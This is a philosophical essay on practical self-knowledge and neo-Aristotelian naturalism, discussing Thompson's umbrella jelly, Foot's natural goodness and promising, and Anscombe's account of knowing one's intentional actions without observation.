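# Knowing the Human Life Form from Within: Practical Self-Knowledge in Thompson, Rödl and Anscombe

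## Life forms and natural norms

Neo-Aristotelian ethical naturalism is the view in moral philosophy that to call a person just or unjust is to say how well she is doing as a human being, roughly as a forester says how well a tree is doing as an oak. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe sketched the modern version at the end of a 1958 paper, and her Oxford colleague Philippa Foot gave it its fullest statement in *Natural Goodness* (2001). Foot relied there on her former student Michael Thompson's work on how people think and talk about living things. Thompson then proposed that people know what is good in a human being by living and acting as human beings, without having to study the species. The German philosopher Sebastian Rödl defends a related view on different grounds. The knowledge both claim people have can be called practical self-knowledge of form.

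If Thompson, Rödl and Anscombe are right, a knower who is not human, such as Thompson's Martian scientist or perhaps an AI system, could collect any number of facts about human beings and might still be missing something. What it would be missing depends on what it is to know the human life form from within, and that depends on the more modest question of what it takes to know anything about a kind of living thing.

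### The umbrella jelly

Thompson opens *Apprehending Human Form*, a lecture published in 2004, with an imagined example from biology. An expert on jellyfish visits a distant reef and finds a tiny specimen with too many mouths, tentacles too short for its size, and an upper part, or bell, so thin that it spreads over the rest like an umbrella. At first she takes it for a deformed cross jelly, a species she knows, and suspects a pollutant in the water. Then she finds that the reef is full of them, and so is a second reef many miles to the south, which no such pollutant could have reached. She concludes that she has found a new species, names it the umbrella jelly and starts to write a monograph.

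Thompson's interest is in the sorts of thing she can now say. He counts five.

- *This is an umbrella jelly.* She brings an individual under a life form, which is the kind of living thing an organism is, considered as the pattern of living that makes sense of its parts and doings.
- *The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles.* She describes how the kind lives. Thompson calls this a natural-historical judgment.
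- *This umbrella jelly is swimming upwards.* She reports what is going on with one animal at one time. This is a vital description.
- *This umbrella jelly is defective, in that it has a broken tentacle.* She evaluates one animal as a member of its kind.
- *An umbrella jelly is defective if it has fewer than 144 tentacles.* She states the general standard.

Thompson denies that vital descriptions of individual organisms come before general statements about their life form. An expert who dissects an umbrella jelly that has never reproduced can still say "these are its reproductive organs". Nothing that has happened in that specimen's life would entitle her to say so, and she is relying on how umbrella jellies live. Similarly, when a bacterium divides, it reproduces, but when a cell in a human body divides in much the same chemical way, the human being grows or repairs itself. Thompson compares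 a life form to a language. The same noises can amount to one statement in French and another, or none, in English, and nobody can tell which by studying the noises alone.

So the expert was already thinking about a life form when she looked at her first specimen, but it was the wrong one. That is why she thought the tentacles were stunted. When she corrected the classification, her evaluation changed too, although nothing had happened to the animal.

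### Why "the S does F" is not a statistic

What follows relies mainly on natural-historical judgments. One such judgment, "The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles," is easily misread as a claim about all or most umbrella jellies.

Thompson's best case against that reading concerns the eggs of the umbrella jelly. According to the monograph, the egg develops into a polyp and the polyp into a medusa, the mature form. The monograph also records that the umbrella jelly lays hundreds of eggs, yet the expert knows that the population has stayed roughly level for generations. If each pair of parents produces three hundred eggs over a lifetime, a level population means that about two of the three hundred grow up. So the monograph's statement about how the egg develops is true, even though nearly every egg is an exception to it.

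Thompson's earlier essay *The Representation of Life* (1995) uses a similar example, the mayfly, which breeds shortly before it dies, although most mayflies die long before breeding. It also gives a logical test. From "the S is F" and "the S is G" one may infer "the S is both F and G". Biology textbooks routinely rely on this inference, but it fails for statistical claims. If 60 per cent of a town's residents own a car and 60 per cent own a dog, as few as 20 per cent may own both. As Thompson puts it, nobody's perfect, because combining enough true judgments about a species produces a description that no member of it, living or dead, fits.

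Thompson argues that a more tempting repair, adding "other things being equal", is circular. On this reading, "the bobcat nurses its cubs" means that each mother bobcat will nurse her cubs unless something interferes, so the reading depends on what counts as interference. Newborn cubs die if left alone and grow if nursed. Nursing still does not count as interfering with what the cubs would have done by themselves, because bobcats, unlike caterpillars, are creatures whose mothers nurse them, which is the judgment the added clause was supposed to explain.

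These judgments are still connected to what individuals do. Thompson accepts that many of the features in the natural history of a kind must appear in many of its members. He denies only that we can infer from this what proportion any particular judgment requires. His examples don't fully explain what makes a particular judgment true if no proportion does, but they show that people make such judgments all the time and that "most" and "all" are bad translations of them.

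From here Thompson gets to evaluation by a short rule. If the S is F, and this S is not F, then this S is defective in that it is not F. He contrasts this with a rule for oddness, by which a thing is odd if it lacks what most others of its sort have. In the case of oddness, the behaviour of the others has "not much" to do with this one. In the case of defect, the expert could not even have identified these strands as tentacles without thinking of the form, so she criticises the animal by the same standard she used to describe it. Neo-Aristotelians call it natural goodness when an organism meets the standard set by its own life form, and natural defect when it fails to.

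Foot is stricter than Thompson about which features set a standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she considers a blue tit that lacks the blue patch on its head. Thompson's rule, applied mechanically, would make the bird defective, since any field guide mentions the patch. Foot says the bird has no defect, because it lives just as well without the patch. For her, the norms come from what a creature needs to live the life of its kind, and this restriction matters a good deal for humans.

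### From sight to justice

To judge whether something is good, we need to know what kind of thing it is being judged as. The same person may be a good dentist and a terrible brain surgeon. Foot used to illustrate this by holding up a scrap of paper, asking her audience whether it was good, and offering to pass it round for closer inspection. Hacker-Wright, who retells the joke in *Philippa Foot's Metaethics*, adds that with a toaster one would know to fetch some bread. For living things, the life form supplies the kind, and Foot claims that people rely on the same form of evaluation when they make moral judgments.

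Her route from plants and animals to ethics goes like this.

1. To judge that a power of a living thing is sound or defective is to measure it by the thing's life form. A house cat that can't see a tomato ripen has nothing wrong with its eyes, and a human being who can't does. A gait that would be lame in a hare is normal in a tortoise.
2. Will and practical reason, the powers by which people decide and act on reasons, belong to the human life form as sight does.
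3. So what makes a human will good, or a piece of human practical reasoning sound, depends on the human life form.
4. It belongs to the human life form to treat considerations of justice as reasons for acting.
5. So a person who gives those considerations no weight has a natural defect. The defect is in her will, where a blind person's is in her sight.

Foot sees differences between a bad will and bad eyesight. Other animals go after the good things they see, she says, whereas "human beings go for what they see as good". Humans act on a conception of what is worth doing, and that conception can be wrong. Bad eyesight is also usually bad luck, while a vice belongs to the agent in a way that lets others blame her for it. Thompson grants that will and reason bring many peculiarities with them, but insists that two species of defect can differ and still belong to a common genus.

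The scheme gives Foot an answer to a problem that had bothered her for decades. In 1972 she compared morality with etiquette. Both tell people what to do regardless of what they want, but someone who doesn't care about etiquette has no reason to follow it, and she asked why morality should be any different. In her late work she thinks it is different, because someone who calls an action unjust claims that something has gone wrong in the agent's practical reason, while someone who calls it "not done" appeals at most to a convention.

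The fourth step is the most open to dispute. In an appendix to *The Representation of Life*, Thompson points out that people who reject justice could accept every step before it. Plato's characters Callicles and Thrasymachus thought that justice was mere convention and that taking it seriously was a weakness. On Thompson's reading, Callicles agrees with Foot about what sort of question this is but has a different picture of a healthy human being. Someone else might say that human practical reason only works out how to get what appetite demands, and that this is what human beings are like. Thompson also suggests that Foot should allow the immoralists to be right about Martians. There may be intelligent creatures in whose lives justice has no place, and if so, there is nothing wrong with them. Anyone who believes, as Kant did, that moral principles bind every rational being will find this hard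 to accept, but it follows from tying the standard to a life form. Foot therefore has to establish the fourth step from facts about human beings, since no general truth about rationality will do so.

### Why human beings need promises

Foot takes her main example, promising, from Anscombe, who starts by observing that people need to get each other to do things. In *Natural Goodness* Foot cites Anscombe's remark that they need to do this without physical force, and far more than other means would allow; the online discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot* reproduces the passage. Dragging a neighbour into a field won't get the harvest in. Authority works only on people who are under it and affection only on people who feel it, and most people also need help from others.

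Promising lets people rely on one another's help. If I help with your harvest today because you have promised to help with mine next week, both harvests come in, even if by then you have no wish to help me. The arrangement depends on your treating your promise as a reason in itself. If people kept promises only when they would have done the thing anyway, promising would add nothing, and nobody would rely on it. Much that is good in human life therefore depends on people being disposed to treat a promise as a reason. Foot, following Anscombe, calls such a thing an Aristotelian necessity, something "necessary because and in so far as good hangs on it". Schwartz (2017), in *Natural Goodness and Normative Evaluation*, reads her as applying one test to all organisms, so that a feature or operation is naturally good if it is an Aristotelian necessity for some aspect of the organism's life. Deep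 roots in an oak and fidelity in a human being both pass this test. Vogler (2020), in *Aristotelian Necessity*, describes neo-Aristotelians as extending the argument to justice, courage and the institutions of a well-ordered society. She adds that some of these are part of the good they make possible.

Foot tests the idea on a case in which breaking a promise would do no damage. An anthropologist has promised a Malayan man never to photograph him, but later gets the chance to take a valuable picture of him undetected. According to the summary in Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.4.3, "The Good Promise-Keeper"*, Foot holds that a promise is a special tool that humans invented to conduct their lives better. The obligation it creates is not absolute, but it isn't cancelled just because breaking the promise would be harmless, and an anthropologist who took the picture would be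 acting defectively.

One might object that although human beings need the practice of promising, the practice would easily survive one photograph. Foot can agree, because her claim is that the anthropologist's will is defective: a promise does not weigh in it as it does in the will of a sound human being. Similarly, a jellyfish with a broken tentacle is defective even if it is currently feeding well. This answer is consistent, though it depends a good deal on the comparison. Whether the thought that his will is defective would give the anthropologist himself any reason not to take the photograph is a separate question.

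### Is this just biology?

Many philosophers suspect that the theory has gone badly wrong by this point, and Thompson collects their complaints. To them it looks like evolutionary ethics, an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is", or a plan to make ethics a branch of biology. Some think that it turns wickedness into a kind of illness. David Wiggins objected to giving facts about human nature an "unconvincing speaking part" in ethics, as if nature could tell people what to do. John McDowell, in an essay that appeared before *Natural Goodness*, suspected naturalists of wanting to step outside their own moral outlook and use facts about human nature to confirm that it is correct. He thinks that ethics doesn't need such confirmation and couldn't get it.

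Foot has a direct reply to the crudest of these charges. She does not measure human goodness by survival and offspring. She says that an inability to have children is a defect in a human being, but that the choice not to have any needn't be, "because human good is not the same as plant or animal good". In her last published essay, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, she discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland who chose death over service in the SS, and she counts his choice as rational.

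Critics can still object that, even if the human good is richer than reproduction, on Foot's view it is a matter of how a certain animal lives, and one learns how an animal lives by observing it. The jellyfish expert learned everything in her monograph, including the evaluations, by observation on a couple of reefs. Doctors and dentists gain their knowledge of human beings in the same way.

Thompson calls the general assumption behind this empiricist and breaks it into five propositions. Two matter most here. One is that the concept *human* comes from observation, as *umbrella jelly* does. The other is that substantive knowledge of any life form can only arise from observation. For Foot, knowledge of right and wrong in human action is knowledge of the human life form. If the second proposition is true, people learn that they should keep their promises by observing members of their species,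 and a mother who teaches her son to keep his word is passing on a zoological finding. This is absurd, so the critics conclude that Foot's theory must be false. Thompson replies that the conclusion needs both Foot's theory and the second proposition, which the critics themselves supplied, and suggests that the coarse empiricism may be theirs.

Thompson's diagnosis fits McDowell's complaint well, since one only has to survey human nature from outside if there is no other way of knowing it. It fits the worry about "is" and "ought" less well, because a fact that someone knows without observation is still a fact. To answer that worry, Thompson has to rely on the argument from the jellies, that what ought to be so in an individual is already so in its form. His diagnosis also doesn't address the separate dispute over whether talk of stable life forms is compatible with modern evolutionary biology.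 The Stanford Encyclopedia lists William FitzPatrick, Jay Odenbaugh and Tim Lewens among the participants in that dispute.

Thompson quickly dismisses an objection from observation, that justice cannot belong to the human form of life because human history is full of massacre and fraud. In a note to the published text of *Apprehending Human Form* (2004), he replies that nearly all of a species' eggs end up starved, eaten or smashed on rocks, and this does not refute the monograph describing the species. The reply is a good one, but if the record of what people have done can't refute the claim that justice belongs to human life, it is hard to see how that record alone could establish it. Callicles can draw his own picture of a healthy man from the same history, so Foot's supporters need to explain how anyone knows which picture is right. Anscombe had already described one sort of knowledge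 that does not rest on observation, an agent's knowledge of what she is intentionally doing. Could human beings know their own life form in a similar way?

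## Knowing what one is doing without observing it

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) is about the difference between what people do on purpose and what merely happens to them. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, credits the book with introducing action as a subject of theoretical philosophy in modern times. Its most disputed thesis is that anyone doing something intentionally knows, without observing herself, that she is doing it. Anscombe calls this practical knowledge and contrasts it with speculative or theoretical knowledge, which must conform to facts that hold independently of it.

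### The question "Why?"

If someone says "I am going to be sick" and you ask why, they will cite evidence or a cause, such as the oysters at lunch. When you ask why of someone who says "I am going for a walk", you are asking for a reason to take a walk. Anscombe distinguishes intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in this second sense.

Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*, traces Anscombe's method to Wittgenstein, her mentor. Anscombe describes the familiar exchange of asking for and giving reasons, and works out which answers fit, instead of looking for a mental ingredient called an intention. The agent may mention something past ("he killed my brother"), explain how we should understand what he is doing, or name something he wants to bring about. An agent who answers "for no particular reason" still accepts the question,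 but one who answers "I didn't know I was doing that" or "it was involuntary" rejects it.

Someone can accept the question "Why?" about what he is doing under one description and reject it under another. In Anscombe's example, a man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank is Smith's. If you ask why he is sawing Smith's plank, he will answer that he didn't know it was Smith's. So he is sawing Smith's plank, but not intentionally. Campbell gives a similar example in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, in which someone intentionally drinks her coffee and accidentally sloshes some of it out of the cup in doing so.

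You can also reject Anscombe's question "Why?" by saying that you knew what you were doing only by observation. If you learn only from the noise that you are drumming your fingers, you aren't drumming them intentionally. Anscombe concludes that intentional actions must be among the things a person knows of herself without observation.

Anscombe models such knowledge on how people know the position of their limbs. Teichman shows that she takes this model from Wittgenstein's late writings. You can say that your knee is bent without looking at it or relying on a tingle as a sign that it is bent. Anscombe counts this as knowledge because you could be wrong about your knee, so there is a difference between knowing and only thinking that you know. She doesn't count being able to say where it hurts as knowledge.

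So far Anscombe has claimed only that an agent's knowledge of what she is doing does not rest on observation. The same is true of much knowledge that has nothing to do with action. You know without looking that your knee is bent, but it would be bent whether or not you knew. Anscombe also mentions the jerk that sometimes runs through the body as one falls asleep, which people know about without observation but do not do on purpose.

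### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe illustrates the positive claim with a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man comes home with margarine and the list has "butter" on it, he can't put things right by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine", because the mistake was in what he did. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in his record, and he should correct it. The list and the record might contain the same words, but they differ in what has to change when the words and the shopping don't match.

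An agent's knowledge of her action works like the list. Campbell imagines thinking that she is drinking her own coffee when she is drinking yours. When you tell her, she puts your cup down and picks up her own, rather than just revising her opinion about whose coffee it is and carrying on drinking. Anscombe, borrowing a remark she attributes to Aristotle's successor Theophrastus, calls this a mistake in performance, not in judgment.

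Anscombe also borrows a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Speculative knowledge, by contrast, is "derived from the objects known". The pangolin, for example, is endangered whether or not anybody knows it. Campbell notes that Anscombe means a formal cause, which is what makes a thing the kind of thing it is, in roughly the way the rules of chess make pushing a piece of wood a move. The word "cause" is misleading because it suggests that the knowledge comes first and then sets the body moving. In section 48, Anscombe explains that without this knowledge what happens would not count as carrying out an intention at all. If you were unaware that you were drinking your coffee, you would not be drinking it intentionally.

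The positive claim is that an agent's knowledge of what she is doing helps to make it the action it is. Campbell uses this to explain the negative claim. Evidence and perception serve to bring a judgment into line with the facts, and if the performance has to come into line with the judgment, the judgment doesn't need that sort of guidance. Her eyes help the performance by helping her reach the right cup. Perception also can't be the basis of knowledge that partly makes its object what it is, because it can only take in what is already there.

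In *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”*, John Schwenkler accepts the positive claim but doubts that agents always know what they are doing without observation. Drawing on Aquinas, he describes practical knowledge as thought that "aims at production" of things within the agent's power. He argues that Anscombe goes too far in giving agents this knowledge of all their intentional actions, because she treats finite human agents too much like an infinite agent such as God.

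Anscombe's leading example in section 45 gives some support to this complaint. A man directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, though he cannot see it and gets no reports. Anscombe admits that his imagination would have to be superhuman. Özaltun replies that the example is meant to show what makes someone the agent, not to describe a realistic builder. The workmen carry the doors and pillars, but he settles what happens next and why, so he is the one building the house. A builder would ordinarily use perception to keep track of the particulars, and here imagination stands in for it. On her reading, his practical knowledge enables him to produce the building, so any observation of the result "would come too late". I find her a better guide to what Anscombe is doing with the example, but Schwenkler's question remains, since real builders do have to look.

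The positive claim matters more for the extension Thompson wants to make, from single actions to the human life form. If practical knowledge were only knowledge that people have without observation, it might simply be an easier way for them to know facts about themselves that a patient scientist could discover with more work.

### Taking a camera upstairs

Suppose a woman is taking a camera upstairs while her brother watches from the hall. He asks why she is climbing the stairs, and she says "I'm taking the camera up". If he asks why she is doing that, she might say that she is photographing the storks on the roof next door. In each answer she names a larger action that she is in the middle of doing, and the action he asked about is part of it.

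Her brother could have worked out most of this without asking, because he can see the camera in her hand and the direction she is going. If he goes back to his newspaper, he no longer has grounds for saying she is still on her way up. But she could shut her eyes and still say what she was doing.

According to Anscombe, who sums up her view as "I do what happens", the sister and her brother both know what is happening on the stairs. In section 29, Anscombe rejects the proposal that the agent knows only the intention in her mind, while an observer knows what happens. Her example is opening a window, which just is making certain movements with a certain result. If the agent's knowledge stopped short of the result, what she does would be separate from what happens, and we could no longer say why the opened window is her doing and not an accidental consequence of her moving her arm.

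So there is one process on the stairs, and the woman and her brother know it in two ways. People often know one fact in several ways, such as by seeing it and hearing about it from a friend, but Özaltun gives two reasons why the case of action is harder. First, a friend's report ultimately depends on somebody having seen the thing, whereas an agent's knowledge is supposed not to depend on anyone's observation, including her own. Second, what she knows is out in the world, away from her body, where observation would seem to be the only way to find anything out.

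The comparison with the shopping list shows how the two ways of knowing differ. Suppose the woman picked up the binocular case by mistake. Her brother, who can see the label, says correctly that she is taking the binoculars upstairs. When he tells her, she comes back down and gets the camera. If instead she had the camera and her brother had misread the label, he would correct what he said, and she would keep taking the camera upstairs.

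The brother's knowledge is also derivative, because it depends on her having knowledge of another kind, while hers does not depend on his in this way. He thinks that she is taking the camera upstairs intentionally. If Anscombe is right, he is therefore thinking of her as someone who knows what she is doing, and he would have to withdraw that thought if he learned that she was sleepwalking. His knowledge needn't be poor, though. He may notice that the strap is trailing, that the third stair creaks and that she is going to be late for lunch, while she notices none of these things. Rödl also uses this contrast between agent and onlooker in an account of self-consciousness.

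### Ten carbon copies

The best-known objection to Anscombe comes from Donald Davidson's 1970s essay "Intending". A man presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies, but he isn't at all confident that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheets. If it is, he is making ten copies, and surely doing so intentionally, since that is what he set out to do. He doesn't believe that he is succeeding, though, so if knowledge requires belief, he doesn't know that he is making ten copies, and Anscombe's thesis is false. According to Özaltun, this argument was so influential that philosophers for a while gave up trying to understand intentional action through the agent's knowledge.

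Anscombe's defenders reply that "he is making ten copies" is not a prediction. A woman hit by a bus halfway across the road was crossing it, although she never reached the other side. Thompson observes that we understand "X is doing A" partly through its contrast with "X did A". In a 2011 essay on Anscombe, which Özaltun quotes, he argues that practical knowledge exists only while the action is unfinished. The copier can therefore know that he is making ten copies without knowing that there will be ten copies when he stops. If he finds the eighth sheet blank, he was making ten copies all along but hasn't finished, and he can go over the writing again.

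Eric Marcus develops a reply along these lines in *Practical Knowledge as Knowledge of a Normative Judgment*. In his example, a man is building a penguin out of Lego when his sister telephones and asks what he is doing. He says "building a Lego penguin" without looking at the half-built model. But he can't build it without looking, because he has to get the colours and proportions right, and he also listens for the click that means a piece is secure. Marcus argues that looking is part of the means to building a penguin, so someone who never looked wouldn't be building one, but it doesn't follow that the man knows what he is building by looking.

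Marcus then takes up a version of Davidson's case in which a man is signing his name through ten sheets of carbon paper. The objector now says that the man's belief isn't knowledge because it isn't safe, meaning that it could easily have been false. Marcus offers three answers.

- If the man has no good reason to think that this will work, his plan is defective, and to that extent he isn't intentionally signing the tenth sheet. A plan that is good enough will usually include some checking.
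- Even if he has a shaky plan, his intention includes being ready to check and to deal with any obstacles he could reasonably expect.
- Safety is the wrong test. It asks whether a belief would still have matched the facts if the facts had been slightly different, and practical knowledge isn't a matter of matching independent facts. What protects the agent from mere luck is that, given her skill, she could not easily have failed.

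The second answer seems to me the most convincing, and it explains why the original example is less damaging than it first looks. But it relies on the man being able to check. Suppose he has only one attempt, because a clerk will take the stack away as soon as he lifts his pen. He presses as hard as he can, and all ten copies come out. If you had asked him what he was doing, his honest answer would probably have been "trying to make ten copies". He had no later chance to put things right, so the point about unfinished actions doesn't help much with his case.

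An Anscombean could deny that Davidson's carbon copier made the copies intentionally, just as nobody intentionally wins a lottery. I don't find this very plausible, since pressing hard is a sensible way to make carbon copies and buying a ticket is a hopeless way to get rich. I think Davidson's example refutes the claim that agents know what they are doing under every description under which they do it intentionally. But the man still knows without observation that he is writing and that he is pressing hard, and if he knew nothing of this kind he wouldn't be trying to make copies. Thompson's use of Anscombe requires only that practical knowledge exists and is central to intentional action, which is compatible with an agent doubting whether the tenth copy is coming out.

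Plain failure is a different problem. Anscombe imagines writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. Suppose the chalk leaves no mark as she says "I'm writing 'I am a fool' on the board". Unlike the woman in the road, she isn't partway through what she says she is doing, because she isn't writing anything.

John McDowell, in a passage that Özaltun quotes, insists that there is knowledge only if what the agent says is "true in the ordinary way". This seems right, because when the performance fails there is no action of that description to know. Some readers have taken a passage in section 45 to mean that practical knowledge survives such a failure and so is independent of what actually happens, but Anscombe herself notices that this would be a strange sort of knowledge. She is still right that the fault lies in the performance. Campbell adds that the agent may have made a false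 judgment as well. Anscombe speaks of "two knowledges" in any operation, one practical and one speculative, and when things go wrong the agent can lose the practical one through a bad performance and the speculative one through a bad judgment.

The woman at the blackboard can't tell from the inside whether the chalk is working. I don't think this shows, as a critic may argue, that all she ever knows without observation is what she intends, even when the chalk works. A hologram of a vase might fool you, but that doesn't show that you never see vases. The objection does raise the question of how she gets from knowing what she intends to knowing what she is writing on the board.

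### Does the agent infer it?

Sarah Paul, in *How We Know What We're Doing* (2009), answers that an agent infers what she is doing. The agent knows what she intends, and she has plenty of background knowledge about her abilities and circumstances, such as that she can climb stairs and that nobody is blocking them. From this she concludes that she is taking the camera upstairs. The inference is quick and needn't be conscious. She doesn't have to watch herself, so the theory explains why her knowledge seems to come without observation. It also easily accounts for the carbon copier, who knows what he intends but doesn't have enough background knowledge to conclude that he is succeeding.

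Kieran Setiya has similar worries, but he thinks that intending to do something already involves believing that one is doing it or will do it. The agent doesn't derive this belief from prior evidence, and she is entitled to it because she knows how to do the thing. On Paul's view, by contrast, the agent moves from her intention to a belief about her action. Paul and Setiya both treat practical knowledge as a kind of true belief.

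An obvious objection to Paul is that agents don't seem to have evidence for what they are doing. As Campbell says, it is out of place to ask someone what her evidence is for thinking that she is drinking coffee. The objection isn't decisive, because people make many inferences without noticing. Paul can say that the question is out of place because the answer is so obvious.

The shopping list makes for a better argument. If the woman on the stairs had simply concluded from evidence that she was taking the camera up, then on discovering the binoculars she would have a false conclusion to correct. She would correct it, but she would also go back for the camera, and inference doesn't explain why. Paul has a reasonable answer to this too. The woman goes back because she still intends to take the camera up, and anyone can agree that actions are supposed to fit intentions. Paul can add that her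 belief about her action is separate, and has to fit the facts like any other belief. If so, we learn something about intention from the shopping list, but nothing about knowledge.

I think this is the main point of disagreement. To resist Paul, Anscombe's supporters have to say that in the good case the intention itself amounts to knowledge, so they need a theory on which knowledge does not require belief. Campbell supplies one. Following John Hyman, she takes knowing a fact to be the ability to use it as a reason. Usually a belief gives people that ability, but she argues that an intention does so when the fact is about their own action. The Lego builder can reach for a piece because he is building a penguin, and Marcus, who draws on the same idea, thinks this is enough for the builder to know that he is building one.

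Campbell also objects to views like Setiya's. Suppose you know both that you are drinking your coffee and that you are sloshing it. If both pieces of knowledge are just beliefs, it is not clear why the first helps to make your action intentional while the second is only knowledge of a spill. She doesn't say that such views can't explain the difference, only that the explanation follows directly if practical knowledge involves intention instead of belief. That is an advantage, but a reader who is confident that all knowledge involves belief could reasonably think it too small to justify giving up that claim.

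### Form or norm?

People who accept Anscombe's positive claim disagree about how to understand it. Rory O'Connell's "I Do What Happens" (2020) discusses two recent accounts, which he calls Formalism and Normativism. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he argues that neither can explain the productive character of practical knowledge, that is, how this knowledge brings anything about.

Formalism starts from the idea of a formal cause. When the woman takes the camera upstairs, she lifts it, climbs, turns at the landing and climbs again. These count as one action because they all belong to what she knows herself to be doing. Richard Moran's reading, in *Anscombe on ‘Practical Knowledge’* (2004), is partly similar. As Özaltun reports it, what the agent knows without observation is the description under which her action is intentional. Özaltun objects that it's unclear how such knowledge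 could have any bearing on what happens. The brother in the hall also knows the right description, but his knowing it doesn't help get the camera up the stairs. A formalist can reply that the woman's knowledge gives her action its structure as she acts, whereas her brother's only captures a structure that is already there. But the formalist then has to explain how her knowledge does this, and calling it a "formal cause" labels the explanation more than it provides one.

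Normativism starts from Aristotle's remark that the conclusion of practical reasoning is an action. Marcus, who defends normativism, takes this to mean that an action is itself a judgment about what to do. If the woman takes the camera upstairs for good reasons, then her taking it upstairs is her judging that this is the thing to do. Her reasons are reasons for the action itself, not just for an intention that then has to produce it. People don't find out what they judge by observing themselves, so if her action is a judgment, she can know it without observation too.

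The view is surprising, and Marcus lists many of the difficulties himself. People do things they judge they shouldn't. Someone could also judge that swimming to the moon is the thing to do without any such action resulting. Matthias Haase, whose objection Marcus discusses at length, points out that an agent also knows how far she has got. You know that the spatula is in the drawer because you put it there, and you don't remember this as if you had watched a stranger's hand do it. But the judgment that something is to be done doesn't seem to include the knowledge that half of it is already done. Marcus thinks he can answer Haase. The objection also challenges Thompson's claim that practical knowledge lasts only as long as the action does.

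Normativism also fits awkwardly with Anscombe's text. Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, quotes her complaint that people take practical reasoning to be ordinary reasoning that leads to a conclusion like "I ought to do such-and-such". Marcus can say that the normative judgment in his account isn't an ordinary conclusion, because it is the action. But if the judgment and the action are not identical, his view becomes the one she complained about.

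Of the two, Normativism would more directly support knowledge of a general norm. "Promises are to be kept" is already a judgment about what to do, only more general than "this promise is to be kept now". If an agent can know the particular judgment without observation, there is no obvious reason why she couldn't know the general one too. Formalism doesn't extend to norms as easily, because it concerns an agent's knowledge of something she is in the middle of doing, and a norm is not an action in progress. Thompson notes that natural-historical judgments lack the contrast between "is doing" and "did" on which talk of actions in progress depends.

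But the step to general norms creates a serious problem for the normativist, because a general judgment is not identical with any action. Someone may judge that promises are to be kept and then break his own, and if keeping promises is good, his judgment isn't what makes it good. So Normativism might explain how people know a norm without observation while leaving out what made practical knowledge special, namely that it helps to make its object what it is. To keep that feature, one would have to apply the formalist idea to the whole kind and claim that the human life form is what it is partly because human beings understand it from within.

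## Thinking of the human life form without observation

To understand the human life form from within, people must first be able to think of it from within. Thompson argues in *Apprehending Human Form* that *human* is a pure concept, meaning that nobody needs to have observed human beings in order to have it. This isn't obvious, since a child seems to get the idea of a human being by meeting some, much as the expert on the reef got the idea of an umbrella jelly. Thompson's claim is about a concept and not yet about any knowledge. But if people could think of their own kind only through specimens, whatever they knew about it would presumably come from specimens too.

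### Five propositions and five replies

According to Thompson, philosophers rarely state the five empiricist propositions outright, but much of what they say depends on them. He opposes each with one of his own.

| Subject | Empiricist proposition | Thompson's proposition |
|---|---|---|
| The concept *life form* | It comes from experience. | It is a pure concept, perhaps a logical one. |
| Concepts of particular life forms | All of them depend on observation, *human* as much as *white oak* or *horseshoe crab*. | *Human*, as human beings have it, is a pure concept attached to one particular life form. |
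| Thoughts about individual organisms | All of them go back to observation. | A mature human being can typically think of one organism without relying on observation. |
| Knowledge of an individual organism | It can only arise from observation. | People sometimes know contingent facts about one organism without observation. |
| Knowledge of a life form | It can only arise from observation. | People characteristically know some general, substantive things about the human life form that do not rest on observing its members. |

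The "one organism" on the right is the thinker herself. Thompson accepts that people got the concept *white oak* from observation, and below the top row his propositions make an exception only for each thinker and her kind. Leaving aside the two rows about knowledge, his argument about the concept *human* runs as follows.

1. To describe anything as alive is already to use the concept of a life form. So nobody could have extracted that concept from observations made without it.
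2. "I" refers to whoever uses it, whether or not she has observed herself.
3. So each of us can think *the life form I bear* without using anything taken from observation.
4. Thinking is a phenomenon of life, and whatever is alive bears a life form. So whenever someone thinks this, there is a life form for her to be thinking of.
5. *Human*, as human beings have it, is a simple concept that refers to the same thing in the same way.
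6. So *human* is a pure concept.

The claim about "I" is the easiest to accept. Every other way of singling out an organism depends on someone having been affected by it. You see it, remember it, infer from footprints that it exists, or learn its name from someone who has met it. But a woman who wakes up numb, in total darkness, with no memory of her own name, can still wonder where she is. Her thought is about her because she is the one thinking it, so she can't be wondering about someone else.

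Oddly, Anscombe denied in her essay "The First Person" that "I" refers to anything. Thompson can avoid this objection because he also describes the life form without using "I", as *the life form of which this very thought is a manifestation*. His other premises are harder to defend.

### Seeing something as alive

Lockhart and Lott (2024), in *Are life forms real?*, call Thompson's argument for the opening premise transcendental, meaning that it concerns what makes a certain kind of thought possible. To recognise something as alive is to recognise it as doing something that living things do, such as digesting, hunting or reproducing. As with the dividing cells, the chemistry doesn't determine which of these is happening, so the observer is already thinking of a life form, even if she has no name for it.

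Thompson extends this to descriptions that look purely physical. To weigh her jelly, the expert has to decide what goes on the scales. The strands hanging from it might be tentacles, parasites, a cancerous growth or waste that hasn't yet come away, and she can't decide whether to include them without some idea of what such a creature is like. She needs the same idea to judge that today's jelly is the one she saw yesterday.

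Thompson also notes that the same forms of judgment fit living things as varied as turnips, slime moulds and tarantulas, and that we can imagine them fitting organisms that live under different physical laws. He infers that the concept of a life form isn't a response to a feature they all share. This is weak support, because dangerous things are just as varied and children learn by experience that things are dangerous. Thompson calls it only a first, intuitive sign, and the stronger evidence is that observers need the idea of a life form to observe living things at all.

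This doesn't mean that zoology can be done without observation. *Is There a Role for 'Human Nature' in Debates About Human Enhancement? (2015)* argues that biologists arrive at their account of the bobcat by watching bobcats, but that it doesn't follow that they began by watching individuals with no idea of a life form. The expert on the reef started with the thought of "this kind of jelly" and learned through fieldwork what kind it was. Lockhart and Lott compare this with Kant's view that people need the concept of a substance to have any experience, but need experience to find out which substances there are.

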